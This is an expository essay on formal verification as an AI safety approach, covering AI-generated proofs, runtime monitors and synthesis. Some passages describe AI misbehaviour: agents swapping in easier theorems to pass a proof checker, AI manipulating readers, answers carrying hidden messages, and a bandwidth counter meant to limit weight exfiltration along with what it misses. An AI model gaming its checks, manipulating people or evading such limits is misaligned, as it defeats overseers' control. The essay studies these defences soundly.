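The 123 successes don't show that Claude could do the same for most of OSS-Fuzz, because the libraries are a small share of the projects there and may be easier than the rest. Still, the experiment covers many programs that, unlike seL4 and Amazon's authorisation engine, were written without any thought of verification. This weakens the pessimist's worry that verification works only on specially designed software, at least for simple properties.

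### Signal's security, down to the machine code

Google DeepMind used AI to prove much stronger properties of a single program, libsignal, which encrypts messages in the Signal app (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026, *AlphaProof Code*).

Signal's protocol has two main parts. A handshake called PQXDH lets two people agree on a secret key, using methods meant to withstand quantum computers. The Triple Ratchet then keeps replacing the key as they exchange messages. The proofs establish that outsiders can't learn the key from the handshake and that each person is really talking to the other. They also establish forward secrecy, meaning someone who steals today's keys can't read yesterday's messages, and post-compromise security, meaning the conversation becomes private again some time after a theft.

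Cryptographers had long proved properties like these for protocols on paper, but an app can still be insecure if its code doesn't follow the protocol. Chaudhuri and colleagues report that their proofs are the first to connect a protocol's security to the unmodified code of a widely used implementation. They work with instructions for AArch64, the kind of processor in most phones.

AlphaProof Code divides the work among several AI agents. One agent writes the specifications in Lean with human guidance. Once people have approved them, other agents search for proofs without human help. A gatekeeper accepts a proof only if Lean's kernel confirms that it proves the approved specification. If the proof didn't have to match that specification, an agent that couldn't prove a theorem might replace it with an easier one. For instance, it could add the assumption that every message is empty, and the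 kernel would accept the proof because it would be a valid proof of the new theorem.

The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor rules that people have to trust. That is about 250 lines of proof for every trusted line.

At the seL4 team's pace of 10,000 lines per person-year, 6.5 million lines would take 650 person-years, and Claude's 180 million lines would take about 18,000. These figures do not measure the labour that AI saved, because experts would have written much shorter proofs. The time experts would have needed to prove the same theorems in their own way is a more relevant comparison, but nobody can observe it for Signal.

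Chaudhuri and colleagues conclude that AI can make verification practical for real-world systems. They all work for Google or Google DeepMind, which has an interest in that conclusion, but they have published the Lean code, so others can check the proofs and read the specifications. One program is weak evidence about software in general. Signal's protocol has a precise public description and cryptographers have studied it for years, so it was unusually clear from the start what the agents had to prove.

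### A copy of Python in Lean

Proofs about machine code apply directly to the program that runs. Another approach is to copy a program into Lean and prove theorems about the copy. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) did this with Claude Opus 5.5 for CPython, the program that runs almost all Python code.

One of its functions counts the numbers in a range. A range that starts at 0 and goes up in steps of 3 to a limit of 10 contains 0, 3, 6 and 9. The function calculates 1 + (10 − 1 − 0) / 3, rounding down, and returns 4. The computer stores these integers in a signed 64-bit format, and the distance between the smallest and the largest is too big for that format. The C code therefore switches to unsigned arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around to zero at 2⁶⁴. The Lean copy has to reproduce the wrapping, or a theorem about it might not be true of the original.

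An agent copies each function line by line. Before anyone tries to prove anything, it runs the copy and the original Python on tens of thousands of inputs and compares the results. A different agent has to approve the work before the function counts as finished.

By November 2026 the agents had finished 4,071 functions, about 16% of CPython. The project had 613,318 lines of Lean and 18,898 theorems and lemmas. At that rate, all of CPython would need about 3.8 million lines. The total may be higher, because the agents had finished 35% of the built-in types but only 10% of the interpreter's core.

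Only tests show that the copy matches the original, a gap that proofs about machine code avoid. The range function takes three 64-bit numbers, so it has about 6 × 10⁵⁷ possible inputs, and tens of thousands of tests could easily miss a rare difference. For a safety proof, such a difference could matter more than anything in the 18,898 theorems.

The project was nevertheless good at finding errors. It led to 418 bug reports, about one for every ten finished functions. Most of the bugs are minor, but about 55 can crash Python or corrupt its memory when somebody runs ordinary Python code.

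### A benchmark from seL4

Counting finished projects doesn't show how often AI fails. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured this on theorems from seL4's existing proofs. Its system proved up to 77.6% of them.

A typical theorem is about swapping two capabilities, the permissions that seL4 gives to programs. It has the form {P} C {Q}, meaning that if P is true before the code C runs, Q is true afterwards. Here C is the swap, P includes the condition that the kernel has no dangling pointers (references to objects that no longer exist), and Q is that it still has none. The human proof has three short steps, which expand the definition of the swap, apply a tool that works backwards from Q to find what must be true beforehand, and finish the proof.

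He and colleagues gave this theorem to GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, two leading general-purpose models of late 2025. Both recognised that it came from seL4, but neither proved it. They misused the tool that works backwards and relied on lemmas that don't exist. Several rounds of error messages from Isabelle did not help.

The system built by He and colleagues uses much smaller models, with as few as 1.7 billion parameters, which they trained on seL4's own proofs. seL4 has only about 20,000 theorems, which is little data for training a language model, so they split each proof into steps. A proof with five steps then provides five examples of what to do next.

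To prove a new theorem, the model takes what remains to be proved as input and generates several possible next steps. Isabelle runs each one. If a step fails, the system tries to repair it using fixed rules. Two other programs then search for counterexamples to what remains, because a step that leaves a false statement to prove cannot lead to a proof. The system continues from the most promising position, judged by the probabilities the model assigned to the steps leading there. If the search stalls, Sledgehammer, a standard Isabelle tool, searches for relevant lemmas and tries to finish the proof.

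Language models trained on the same benchmark in an earlier project had proved 88 of 1,077 theorems, or 8%. In another study, GPT-4 had proved 20% of a set of easier seL4 theorems, even though almost 40% of the set had one-line proofs.

An AI system that proves 77.6% of theorems can save less than 77.6% of the work if the theorems it fails to prove are harder. In a project with 1,000 theorems, for example, the 776 that AI can prove might take an expert one day each, and the other 224 might take three days each. AI would then save 776 of 1,448 days, or about 54%. He et al. also measured the effect on experts directly and found that working with the system reduced their proof-writing effort by 79.8% on average.

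The benchmark supplies every theorem's statement and the libraries needed to prove it, so it leaves out much of the work that made seL4 expensive. The original team had to find the kernel's invariants itself. seL4's proofs are also public, so some of them may have been in the models' training data before He and colleagues trained the models further.

The failures of GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro are already a poor guide to what general-purpose models can do. Each model reasoned for about a minute, while agents in later projects worked for days and could test their ideas in a proof assistant as they went. The Signal proofs appeared only four months after this benchmark result.

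### How much labour AI saves

Other estimates of the saving range from about fourfold to about three-hundredfold.

One of the lower estimates comes from Lean (2026), in slides for a June talk. Engineers working with Claude verified the borrow checker of Move, a programming language for handling digital assets, in 27 working days. The borrow checker rejects programs that might misuse references to data. Verifying it without AI would have taken an estimated five to six months, so the work went four or five times faster.

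The proof has 39,000 lines, so it grew by more than 1,400 lines per working day. The seL4 team averaged about 45 lines per person per day. Daily output was about thirty times as high, but the work was only four or five times as fast. Part of that gap may reflect the number of people involved or differences between Lean and Isabelle, but it probably also means that experts working without AI would have written a shorter proof.

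The highest estimate comes from Theorem Labs' *lf-lean*, which describes how AI translated all 1,276 statements in *Logical Foundations*, a textbook written in Rocq, into Lean and proved that the translations were faithful. The models handled 97% of the statements on their own. People then solved six very difficult ones in about two days, and the models finished the rest. Theorem Labs estimates that people would have needed three person-months for the translation and 2.5 person-years for the proofs. At about 220 working days a year, that is roughly 600 days of work, or 300 times the two days people spent.

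That ratio leaves out the time Theorem spent building its tools. It also depends on Theorem's own estimate of the human effort, and the company benefits if the saving looks large. The task was unusually favourable too, because the original text served as the specification for a faithful translation. Most engineers have no such text and must decide for themselves what their program should do.

Theorem concludes that verified software can grow without any extra human oversight. Its experiment supports this for translation, where software can generate each new specification. The Anthropic experiment supports it for crashes, since any program with a fuzz test already has a specification. But people had to guide and approve the agent that wrote Signal's security properties. How much labour AI saves therefore depends heavily on where the specification comes from.

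### What the extra length costs

SiliconANGLE reports that several dozen agents generated 6 billion tokens (words or parts of words) to produce the Fermat proof, or about 460 for each line of the finished proof. The model was internal and had no public price, but at an illustrative $30 per million tokens, the output alone would have cost $180,000. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, people wrote only the one-line statement of the theorem and sometimes commented on priorities or offered encouragement. Mathematicians had expected the work to take several years. The 11 days it took don't include earlier attempts, which Anthropic says failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together well. The successful run used Prove2Me, a platform that records which theorems depend on which, so that agents can decide what to prove next.

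About 2.5 million of the proof's 13 million lines are automatically generated boilerplate, and about 7% of the remaining lines came from the failed attempts. Most of the proof is not yet in a form that could be added to Mathlib. A human author would have good reasons to shorten it, since colleagues might want to read it or reuse parts of it, but an AI whose work only has to pass a proof checker can leave it as it is.

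Software proofs about machine code are also longer because they have to cover more detail. In C, storing a number in a list takes one line. The compiled version may use separate instructions to calculate an address, check it against a limit and write to memory. The proof has to show that the address is right and that the write doesn't damage anything else the program needs, such as the record of where to continue when the current function ends. This extra detail, rather than AI's wordiness, explains some of the difference between seL4's ratio of proof to code and the much higher ratios in the AI experiments.

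Langley argues that the contents of a proof hardly matter once the statement is right, because only the proof's existence counts. He makes two exceptions. A complicated proof can make a checker use enormous amounts of memory, as the Fermat proof did. Engineers have also traditionally had to organise proofs carefully so they could repair them when the code changed.

He suggests that the second problem may become less important if AI can simply write a new proof. That would have helped the seL4 team when it added reply capabilities, but changes would still cost money. If an AI had to redo all 600,000 lines of a proof after a small edit to the program, the owner would pay for the whole search again, whereas a well-organised proof might need changes to only a few lemmas. Good organisation would then save computing costs instead of experts' time.

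## The argument for verifying only coarse or local properties

After an edit, an AI has to redo only the proofs that depend on the edited part. Some proofs about a machine's safety don't depend on its planning software. Once an engineer has checked a car's mechanical speed limiter, for example, nobody needs to check it again when the owner installs more capable planning software. The third approach is to prove a few limits of this kind and leave the rest of the AI's behaviour unverified.

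Enforcing the limit outside the complicated part makes the effort of verification depend on the limit and the machine, however sophisticated the proposer is. A modest specification isn't enough by itself. The no-crash theorems about open-source libraries were modest, but their proofs still had to cover every instruction the program might run.

### Safety and liveness

Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, treat a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states and a property as a set of runs. A safety property requires that some bad thing never happens, such as a robot and a person being in the same aisle. A run that violates a safety property does so at an identifiable moment, and nothing later in the run can undo the violation.

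A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, for example that the robot eventually collects every order. No finite record of events can prove that this property has failed, because the robot might still collect an order no matter how long it has been waiting. Adding a deadline, as in "the robot collects every order within an hour", makes it a safety property, because it then fails at a definite moment.

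Alpern and Schneider proved that every property combines a safety property with a liveness property. For example, a requirement might be that the gate stays shut until the robot leaves the aisle, which is the safety part, and that the robot eventually leaves, which is the liveness part.

An invariant is enough to prove safety. Proving liveness requires showing that the system keeps getting closer to the good outcome, which usually means analysing the software responsible for making progress. That is the complicated part, so people who take this approach prove safety and rely on testing for the rest. A device outside the software can also enforce a safety property by blocking any step that would violate it.

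The weakness of verifying only a safety property is that a robot can satisfy it by never leaving the corridor. When inaction is dangerous, as with a ventilator, the specification also needs a deadline for acting.

### A simple controller in reserve

The Simplex architecture lets an unverified controller run a machine while a simpler, verified one stands by, with a verified rule for switching between them. Crenshaw (2008), citing a 2001 paper by the computer scientist Lui Sha, describes it as a way to combine the safety of the verified controller with the features of the unverified one.

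Suppose a car is heading towards a wall 50 metres away and can brake at 6 m/s². A car that travels at speed v and brakes at a rate a needs v²/2a metres to stop. If it has d metres clear, it can avoid the wall only if

v² ≤ 2ad.

Here 2ad is 2 × 6 × 50 = 600, so the car must stay below about 24.5 m/s, or 88 km/h. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state admissible if it breaks no limit, and recoverable if the backup controller can also keep the system safe from then on. At 30 m/s the car's state is admissible because it has not hit anything yet, but it is not recoverable because the car can no longer stop in time.

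The backup controller brakes as hard as it can. Ten times a second, the planner requests an acceleration, and the switch calculates what the car's speed and position would be a tenth of a second later if the car followed the request. If that state is recoverable, the car follows the request. Otherwise, the backup brakes. For example, if the car is travelling at 20 m/s and the planner requests an acceleration of 2 m/s², the car would reach 20.2 m/s at 48 metres from the wall. The limit there is 24.0 m/s, so the switch allows the request. If the car were travelling at 24 m/s from the same position, even holding a steady speed would put it 47.6 metres from the wall, where the limit is 23.9 m/s, so the backup would take over.

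The proof takes three sentences. The car starts in a recoverable state. At every step, either the planner's requested action or the backup's braking leads to another recoverable state. So the car never hits the wall.

The switch would do the same arithmetic whether the planner were ten lines of code or a network with a trillion parameters. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) conclude in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* that verifying safety gets no harder as the main controller becomes more complex, and that nobody has to repeat the verification when that controller changes.

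The F-16 fighter has a system of this kind, with the pilot as the unverified controller. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The system then performed its only manoeuvre, rolling the wings level and pulling up.

Even so, "do not hit the ground" required a long specification. The system must not take over during landing or mid-air refuelling, when the aircraft is too slow, or when a subsystem it relies on has failed. The pilot must be able to switch it off. Its designers ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. This ranking helped pilots accept the system. One pilot had warned that a single false alarm would probably lead them to turn it off.

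Working out which states are recoverable takes the most work. For the car it takes one line of algebra, because only speed and distance matter. Hobbs and colleagues report that the usual methods scale poorly to systems with many variables and may find only a small part of the true recoverable set, so the backup would often intervene unnecessarily. A common alternative is to simulate the backup controller from the proposed next state while the machine is running, and to allow the step only if the simulation ends somewhere safe. Running one short simulation is usually feasible, but its errors grow with its length.

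Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, replace the proof about the backup with checks at run time, so even the backup can be unverified. The backup repeatedly proposes a route to safety, and a monitor checks it. If a route fails, the machine can follow the last one that passed. In one of their case studies, neural networks controlled groups of F-16s and sometimes issued unsafe commands, but the aircraft provably never collided.

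*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* uses this design to answer the objection that proofs will cover only short periods. The verifier only has to show that the backup could still recover a couple of steps from now, so it doesn't have to follow a long plan to the end.

A better planner for the same car therefore adds no verification work. But if people use more capable AI to run a power grid, someone has to work out which states of the grid are recoverable.

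### Shields and barrier functions

Researchers call this kind of filter a shield when it surrounds a system that learns by trial and error. A shield replaces an unsafe action before it takes effect. Developers could instead penalise unsafe actions during training, but Hobbs and colleagues point out that penalties do not guarantee safe behaviour once the system is in use.

A shield for the warehouse needs two rules. A robot may enter an aisle only if the gate is shut and nobody is inside, and a gate may open only if no robot is in the aisle. Together they preserve the original controller's invariant, even with a second robot. If both robots are in aisle 3 and the first leaves and requests that the gate open, the shield keeps the gate shut until the second has left too. The rules don't prevent the robots from colliding with each other.

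Switching abruptly to full braking is safe but unpleasant for passengers. Control barrier functions allow a gentler response. They rely on a function h(x) that measures the safety margin in state x and is zero or positive exactly when the state is safe. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, require every control input u to satisfy

ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x)).

Here ḣ is the rate at which the margin changes, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. A large margin is allowed to shrink quickly. As it gets smaller it must shrink more slowly, and at zero it cannot shrink at all, so it never becomes negative.

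For the car, the margin is h = 12d − v², and the input u is its acceleration. With the simple choice α(h) = h, the condition works out as

u ≤ h/2v − 6.

With 50 metres clear, a car at 15 m/s may accelerate at up to 6.5 m/s², so the filter barely restricts the planner. At 20 m/s the car must brake at 1 m/s² or more, and at 24 m/s it must brake at 5.5 m/s² or more. The filter passes the planner's request through if it meets the condition, and otherwise substitutes the closest input that does.

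The Robotarium, a laboratory whose small wheeled robots anyone can program over the internet, uses barrier functions to prevent collisions. Its operators need only one filter based on these functions for every program. They don't verify the programs users submit, which Hobbs and colleagues say would be prohibitively difficult. The case is favourable because the robots move simply enough for the operators to calculate the safe set in advance.

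### Checking the parts separately

Checking local properties can also reduce the work of verifying a system with many parts. In assume-guarantee reasoning, each part has a contract stating what it guarantees and what it assumes about the others. If every part meets its contract, and every assumption follows from another part's guarantee, the whole system has the desired property.

In the warehouse, the gate's maker proves that the gate stays shut while its lock signal is on. The sensor's maker shows that the sensor reports an aisle as empty only when it is. The robot's programmer assumes both and proves that the robot locks the gate, waits for that report before it enters, and releases the lock only after it leaves. If the gate gets a new motor, only the gate's maker has to redo a proof.

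Twenty components with ten states each have 10²⁰ combined states, but checking the components one at a time means checking only 200, because the numbers of states add instead of multiplying. Each check also needs a rough model of how the neighbouring components may behave, but even if that makes every check ten times larger, the total is only 2,000. Tegmark and Omohundro make the same point about proof search, where splitting a proof into two halves of length n reduces the number of candidates from about 2²ⁿ to 2ⁿ + 2ⁿ. When n is 30, the number falls from about a billion billion to about two billion.

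*A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) combines contracts with Simplex. It derives the switching rule for each component from that component's own assumptions, so engineers don't have to model the whole system first.

The method can fail if the assumptions are circular. Suppose two robots meet head-on in the corridor, and each robot's programmer has proved that the robot will eventually back out if the other does. Both proofs are correct, and both robots can stay there forever. Circular assumptions can work for safety properties if each guarantee extends one step beyond the assumption it relies on. Suppose both robots start slowly, and each is certain to move slowly at the next step as long as both have moved slowly so far. Then neither can be the first to speed up. But if each guarantee covers only the moments when the other robot is slow,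 both could speed up at the same moment without violating either guarantee.

Missing assumptions are probably the more common problem. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft with one monitor that prevents it from hitting the ground and another that keeps it inside a geofence, a boundary drawn on a map. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground and leave the geofence, the system may avoid the ground first and cross the boundary as a result. Each monitor works if it is the only one issuing commands, but neither contract includes that assumption.

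An integrated system could choose a manoeuvre that satisfies both limits, but Hobbs and colleagues say integration greatly increases cost and development time. Two monitors form one pair that might conflict, and twenty form 190. So the total cost is the sum of the separate costs only when the parts hardly affect each other.

### Whether a few limits can prevent a catastrophe

Dalrymple and colleagues say that how detailed a world model must be depends on the specification. A specification that only limits collisions with a wall needs a model with two numbers. "Never cause a catastrophe" is just as short to write, but almost anything might be relevant, so the model would have to be enormous. To keep verification manageable, people have to choose narrower specifications and then argue, without a proof, that these cover the outcomes that matter.

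One gap in that argument is that an AI can do harm without breaking any of the limits. For example, a car that never hits a wall can still deliver a bomb, and an AI system that only answers questions can manipulate the people who read its answers. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes the approach as a poor fit for chatbots and for problems that depend on what particular individuals do.

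The post suggests a coarse limit on how much an AI can communicate. If the AI must prove both that its solution is correct and that no other solution exists, it can only give that solution or decline, so its choice conveys at most one bit of information. A thousand such answers could carry a hidden message of at most 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters of text. But few useful questions have exactly one acceptable answer, and a commenter on the post asked how much economically valuable work would remain under this restriction.

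Harm can also come from variables the model leaves out. The car's limit assumes that it can always brake at 6 m/s². Suppose the planner brakes so often on a long descent that the brakes overheat and can slow the car at only 2 m/s². A car driving at the 24.5 m/s limit would then hit the wall at 20 m/s. An engineer could allow for this by assuming 2 m/s² all the time, but that would hold the car to 14 m/s even when its brakes were cold. The check itself would take no more work with a more capable planner, but keeping the model accurate enough might.

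Third, a whole system can fail even though every part stays within its own limits. Power stations disconnect from the grid when its frequency falls too far, because running at low frequency can damage their generators. Each disconnection protects one station but makes the frequency fall further for the rest, which then disconnect too. This can black out a whole region even though no generator violated its own safety property.

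Simplex also needs a safe state to return to. A car can stop, but nobody has a backup controller that could recall a released virus or delete every copy of a leaked file. In such cases the monitor has to block the last step before recovery becomes impossible, and somebody must have identified that step in advance.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop where Dalrymple and colleagues drafted their framework, commented on the same post that he doesn't believe anyone will be able to verify non-trivial safety properties this way. He called run-time monitoring an excellent idea, but said it would be pointless if the guarantee were real. That objection is less persuasive, because monitoring is meant to catch errors in the model. He also demanded a working demonstration, and that challenge is harder to answer.

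### Guarding the machines that could do the most damage

Supporters reply that the worst outcomes require physical equipment or large amounts of computing, and that both come in few enough kinds to guard. Tegmark and Omohundro consider a terrorist group that uses AI to design a virus, has a laboratory make the DNA, and releases the virus from drones. Blocking any one of these steps would stop the plan. They propose enforcing safety at each step with "provable contracts", in which secure hardware checks that a request meets a formal specification before a machine acts.

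Their paper said that AI should produce only biochemical designs that are provably safe for humans, which would require a detailed model of biology. In a later comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, Omohundro described a much simpler rule for DNA synthesisers. A biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, and a gatekeeper inside each machine would block all others. The property to prove is that the machine never makes a sequence that isn't on the list, and the gatekeeper only has to compare strings of letters to enforce this.

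The proof would not rule out mistakes by the board. A customer might also order several permitted fragments and join them into a forbidden sequence. The list would also obstruct legitimate research. There are about 10⁶⁰ possible sequences of just 100 letters, and biologists constantly need ones that nobody has made before. The board would have to review each one, so the number of reviews would grow with the amount of research, and capable AI would presumably generate a great deal of research.

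The rule is also useless against a machine without a gatekeeper. Omohundro notes that today's synthesisers let anybody make anything, so owners would have to replace or modify them all. Somebody with physical access could also try to bypass the gatekeeper. Tegmark and Omohundro want hardware that erases its cryptographic keys when it detects tampering, but they acknowledge that an attacker could then disable a machine just by triggering the detector. They list provable tamper detection and trustworthy sensors among the unsolved problems.

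Limits on computing avoid some of these difficulties because the equipment sits in a few large data centres. More than 20 experts consulted for *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranked formal verification of security properties ninth in importance among measures for securing AI. The paper's example is a mechanism that provably prevents unauthorised exfiltration, such as an AI system sending a copy of itself to an outside computer. The paper discloses that one of its authors co-founded a company that sells tools for overseeing AI agents.

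A crude version of such a mechanism would be a counter on the data centre's only outgoing cable. If a model's parameters take up 2 terabytes and the counter cuts the connection after 2 gigabytes a day, a complete copy would take 1,000 days to leave. An engineer could verify the counter in an afternoon and wouldn't need to check it again when the company trained a more capable model.

But the limit would conflict with selling the service, because a million customers who each received 10 kilobytes of text a day would need five times the allowance. Also, 2 gigabytes a day is still enough for the text of several thousand books, and the counter does not check the content of any of it.

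## The argument for building systems correct from the start

An attempt to prove that a finished system is safe can fail even when the system is safe, because nobody designed it to be provable. The fourth approach avoids this by producing the system and the proof together. The oldest form of this approach is synthesis, in which a program computes a system from its specification. The method ensures that the system meets the specification, and if no system can meet it, the designer learns this before building anything.

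### An arbiter for two clients

Reactive synthesis produces systems that keep responding to their surroundings, such as controllers and chips. Pnueli (2006), in *Synthesis of Designs*, uses the example of an arbiter that shares one resource between two clients. In each round, client i either requests the resource (rᵢ is true) or doesn't, and the arbiter either grants it (gᵢ is true) or doesn't. The arbiter must never grant both clients the resource at once, and every request must eventually lead to a grant. In linear temporal logic, where G means "always" and F means "eventually", the specification is

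G ¬(g₁ ∧ g₂), G (r₁ → F g₁) and G (r₂ → F g₂).

Synthesis treats this as a game. In each round the environment chooses the requests, and then the system chooses the grants. The system wins if the whole infinite sequence of rounds satisfies the specification, so a strategy that wins against every sequence of requests is a correct arbiter. Here the system can win by alternating grants between the two clients, which requires one bit of memory. Without memory, it would make the same choice every time both clients made a request, and one of them could wait forever.

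This arbiter wastes half its grants when only one client is active. Suppose the designer adds a rule that a client can get a grant only in a round when it requests one. Now the environment can win by making both requests in the first round and none after that. The arbiter can serve only one client in that round, and the new rule stops it from serving the other later. A synthesis tool would report that no arbiter meets the specification and give the environment's winning strategy as the reason.

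Some sequences of rounds do satisfy the new specification, such as any in which the clients take turns. Methods from around 1981 searched only for such a sequence. *Synthesis of Reactive(1) Designs* (Bloem, Jobstmann and colleagues, 2011) points out that these methods ignored the need to treat the environment as an adversary.

The designer can fix the specification by assuming that each client keeps requesting the resource until it gets a grant. The arbiter can then serve whichever client is requesting it or, if both are, the one it didn't serve last, so no client waits more than one extra round.

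### Why synthesis is harder than checking

Deciding whether an LTL specification has a winning strategy is 2EXPTIME-complete. For a specification of length n, the time can grow roughly like 2 to the power 2ⁿ, and no algorithm can avoid doubly exponential growth in the worst case. Checking an existing system against one is only PSPACE-complete.

The two exponentials come from two steps in the standard method. The tool first turns the formula into an automaton that tracks unfinished obligations, as an LTL model checker does. Ten obligations can require up to 1,024 states. This automaton may rely on guesses about what will happen later, but an arbiter has to act before the clients' later behavior is known. The tool therefore builds a second automaton that follows every combination of guesses at once, which can require roughly 2¹⁰²⁴ states, or about 10³⁰⁸.

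Bloem and colleagues write that this result gave synthesis a reputation for being hopelessly intractable and discouraged many engineers from trying it. The result also counts against the idea that building a system correctly must be easier than checking it afterwards, because a synthesis tool has to do the designer's work as well as the verifier's.

Synthesis needs a fuller specification too. A tool given only the warehouse's safety rule could return a controller that never moves the robot, so the designer must also write down everything the robot is supposed to achieve.

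### A restricted language and a bus arbiter

Designers can reduce the cost by writing specifications in a less expressive language. Bloem and colleagues use one called General Reactivity of rank 1, or GR(1). A GR(1) specification contains starting conditions, rules about what may happen in a single step, and one formula of the form

(GF p₁ ∧ … ∧ GF pₘ) → (GF q₁ ∧ … ∧ GF qₙ).

GF p means that p is true infinitely often. The formula requires that if every assumption p about the environment is true infinitely often, then every guarantee q is too. For the arbiter, q₁ would be "client 1 is not making a request, or it has the grant". Since clients keep asking until they get a grant, q₁ would stay false forever if the arbiter never answered client 1's request.

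The algorithm works backwards from each guarantee. It finds the states from which the system can make q₁ true in one round whatever the environment does, then the states from which the system can force a move to those, and so on. The resulting strategy aims for q₁, then q₂, and starts again after reaching qₙ. If N is the number of states, the algorithm takes at most about m × n × N² steps, each of which can handle a whole set of states. Doubling N multiplies this limit by four, which is far better than doubly exponential growth. But each extra on/off variable doubles N, so GR(1) doesn't remove state explosion.

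The system can also satisfy the formula by making one of the assumptions permanently false. Suppose the warehouse gates could keep people in as well as out, and the designer assumed that aisle 3 would always empty again eventually. A controller could then satisfy the formula by locking somebody in aisle 3 and never collecting another order.

GR(1) cannot express every LTL requirement. For example, it cannot require that each of two clients keeps receiving grants if that client keeps making requests. This takes two independent implications, one for each client, and GR(1) allows only one. Designers can often ask for something stronger instead, such as a grant for every request, and Bloem and colleagues found that specifications they couldn't translate were uncommon. Requiring something to happen "as soon as possible" also needs an algorithm that takes more computation.

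The main test was to synthesize an arbiter for the AMBA AHB bus, a standard from the chip designer Arm that lets up to 16 components, called masters, share access to the rest of a chip. The specification had four assumptions and 11 guarantees. Synthesis took a few seconds for two masters, about an hour and a half for ten, and 21 hours for twelve, or about 14 times as long as for ten. If each further pair of masters multiplied the time by the same factor, synthesis for all 16 would take nearly six months.

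The synthesised circuit for ten masters was about a hundred times as large as a hand-written one. The size of the hand-written circuit hardly depended on the number of masters. A human designer can use the same simple scheme for any number, as with the invariant for the warehouse aisles, while the algorithm derived its circuit from a strategy for one particular number.

Synthesis also gives no guarantee once an assumption fails. In the two-client example, if a client withdrew one request early, an arbiter that never granted anything again would still count as correct. A human engineer would be unlikely to design such an arbiter, but a synthesis algorithm could produce one unless the specification rules it out. Bloem and some of the same colleagues later developed methods for synthesising systems that respond reasonably when the environment violates the assumptions.

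### What synthesis tools can build now

Researchers have held an annual competition for synthesis tools since 2014. Jacobs, Pérez and colleagues (2024), in *The Reactive Synthesis Competition (SYNTCOMP)*, report that industry had adopted model checking but still not synthesis. The 2021 competition had 942 LTL specifications, with a median of four input signals and three outputs, and maximums of 70 and 64. The winner solved 90% of the problems, but the organisers generate larger versions of problems that become too easy, so comparing scores from different years doesn't measure progress.

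The best conventional tools translate the specification into an automaton and then solve a game on it. According to Křetínský, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2025, *SemML*), one of these tools, Strix, won the synthesis competition for years until SemML, which uses machine learning to guide the search, overtook it in deciding whether a specification has a solution. The 2025 competition gave each tool an hour and 160 gigabytes of memory for each of 1,586 LTL specifications. The winner, ltlsynt, solved 1,297, and SemML solved 1,295.

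Language models have since done better. In *Natural Synthesis* (2026), a model reads the specification and writes a circuit in Verilog, a language for describing hardware. The model can instead answer that no circuit can meet the specification, in which case it writes a winning strategy for the environment. A model checker tests the answer and, if the answer is wrong, returns a counterexample. GPT-5.5 solved 1,392 of the 1,586 problems at the first attempt and 1,467 (92%) after two rounds of corrections.

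Two months earlier, Egolf, Zhou and Tripakis (2026), in *Can LLMs Perform Synthesis?*, had found that conventional tools solved more problems than a 32-billion-parameter version of the open model Qwen. GPT-5, given one attempt at each problem, solved 229 of the 1,586. The experiments differed in more than the model. Egolf and colleagues asked for circuits made of individual logic gates, counted only specifications that have a solution, and let GPT-5 reason less. Reasoning matters a great deal, since GPT-5.5 solved only 123 problems without it.

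In one problem, a circuit must signal when all 27 of its clients have finished a task. The language model's solution is 18 lines of Verilog that record which clients have finished. That record can take 134 million values, but the reasoning behind the design is the same for any number of clients. *Natural Synthesis* also covers 57 families of problems at the largest size in the competition. The best conventional tools solved 19, while the two language models solved about 38 and 41.

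A circuit that a language model writes is no longer correct by construction, because the model may be wrong. The guarantee comes from the model checker, which was limited to ten minutes and 32 gigabytes for each circuit, and *Natural Synthesis* calls for better verification methods to overcome this bottleneck. The comparison also leaves out how much reasoning the models used, and each further gain in problems solved required multiplying that amount. The most successful way of synthesising circuits now relies on an AI to propose them and a verifier to check them, which brings back the work of verification that synthesis was meant to avoid.

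### Adding detail one step at a time

In stepwise refinement, the designer starts with a simple model that clearly meets the specification and adds detail in stages, so nobody has to find the whole design at once. At each stage, a proof shows that the more detailed version does nothing that the simpler one forbids.

In the simplest model of the warehouse, each aisle belongs either to people or to the robot. Only the owner can enter, and ownership changes only while the aisle is empty, so the robot and a person never share an aisle.

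The next model adds gates and sensors, and the designer must define ownership in terms of them. The robot owns an aisle from when the controller detects that it is empty behind a shut gate until the controller reopens the gate. Every event in the detailed model must then match a permitted event in the simple model or leave the simple model's state unchanged. When the sensor shows that aisle 3 is empty, ownership passes to the robot, which is allowed because nobody is inside. When a person walks out past a shut gate, ownership stays the same. If the designer had forgotten the instruction to wait, the robot could enter an aisle that still belonged to people, and the proof would fail before anybody wrote code.

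A third stage could turn the controller into a program. The proof would compare the program only with the model of the gates, so nobody would have to reason again about people in the warehouse. The proofs of seL4 and CompCert are layered this way.

The layers also restrict later changes. Suppose a faster controller left the gate open whenever nobody was close enough to walk in before the robot came out. This would fit the ownership model, so the first proof would still hold, but the designer would need a new model of the gates and new proofs for everything below that model.

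### Writing the code and the proof together

A language model can now plan a program, write it, state what it should do and prove that it does so, all in one run. In *Trustworthy Software Project Generation*, Fang and Xiong (2026) gave an agent based on Claude Opus 4.7 the written requirements for an interpreter, a program that imitates a processor, and nobody intervened after the start. The interpreter had to carry out the 47 basic instructions of the RISC-V design.

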